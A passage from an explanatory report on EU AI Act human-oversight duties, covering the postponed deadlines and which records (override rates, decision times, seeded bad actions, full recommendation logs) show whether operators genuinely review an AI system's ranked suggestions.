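These duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring and critical infrastructure. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duty of human oversight is unchanged for the Annex III uses. The legal scholar Vera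 Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and have only given the EU more time.

Article 14 requires that operators can be aware of over-reliance, but it doesn't limit how much they may over-rely. A training slide about automation bias might largely satisfy the requirement on paper. A company would have to use its records to show whether operators really choose.

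### Which records to keep

The obvious measure to record is the *override rate*, the share of decisions in which the operator chooses an action other than the top-rated one. In the example, the operator does this in 18 of 200 decisions, or 9%. Results can differ widely at the same override rate.

| Right top actions rejected | Wrong top actions corrected | Override rate | Right decisions out of 200 |
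|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 9% | 146 |
| 10 | 8 | 9% | 158 |
| 2 | 16 | 9% | 174 |

A low override rate may mean that nobody is checking or that the AI system is very good, while a high rate may mean that operators are careful or that the proposed actions are bad. If managers set a target for overrides, operators can meet it by swapping one action for another with the same rating. The override rate becomes useful once the company also simulates the rejected action and records whether it was better than the operator's choice. A rate of exactly zero over hundreds of varied cases should still prompt questions, particularly if the AI system was wrong in some of them.

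Decision times are informative mainly when they are very short. If reading five actions takes at least 20 seconds and an operator confirms the first one after two, the operator has not compared them. A long time is much weaker evidence that the operator did compare them, since the operator may have been on the telephone. Slower decisions also weren't more accurate in Benk and Miller's experiment. If operators take longer when the top scores are close or the forecast is uncertain, that is better evidence of comparison than a long time alone.

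The flight-planning experiments showed that a record of which actions the operator opened has a similar weakness. Written reasons help if they mention something specific, such as a crew or a faulty switch. They don't help if most of them read "agreed with system", because an operator can write that just to fill in a required field.

Better evidence comes from records that the company sets up in advance. In a random sample of cases that aren't urgent, it can ask operators for a first choice before they see the list, which shows how often the list changes their minds and in which direction. In training exercises, it can put a known bad action at the top, such as one that switches a substation where people are working, and count how often operators notice. If they catch 5 of 20 such actions, the catch rate is 25%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The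 rate will probably be lower in daily work, because people expect tricks in an exercise.

Measuring whether the operator's choice improves the result requires a log of the whole list as the operator saw it, including the scores, the order and the time the list appeared, because a log of only the chosen action leaves out the actions the operator rejected.

The company should also record what happens to operators who override. *From model failure to system harm* cites recent work which argues that meaningful oversight requires a clinician who is present and also has the knowledge to judge the advice, room to think, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. If a grid operator has to telephone a supervisor to reject the top action but can accept it with one click, a low override rate may only reflect reluctance to make the call.
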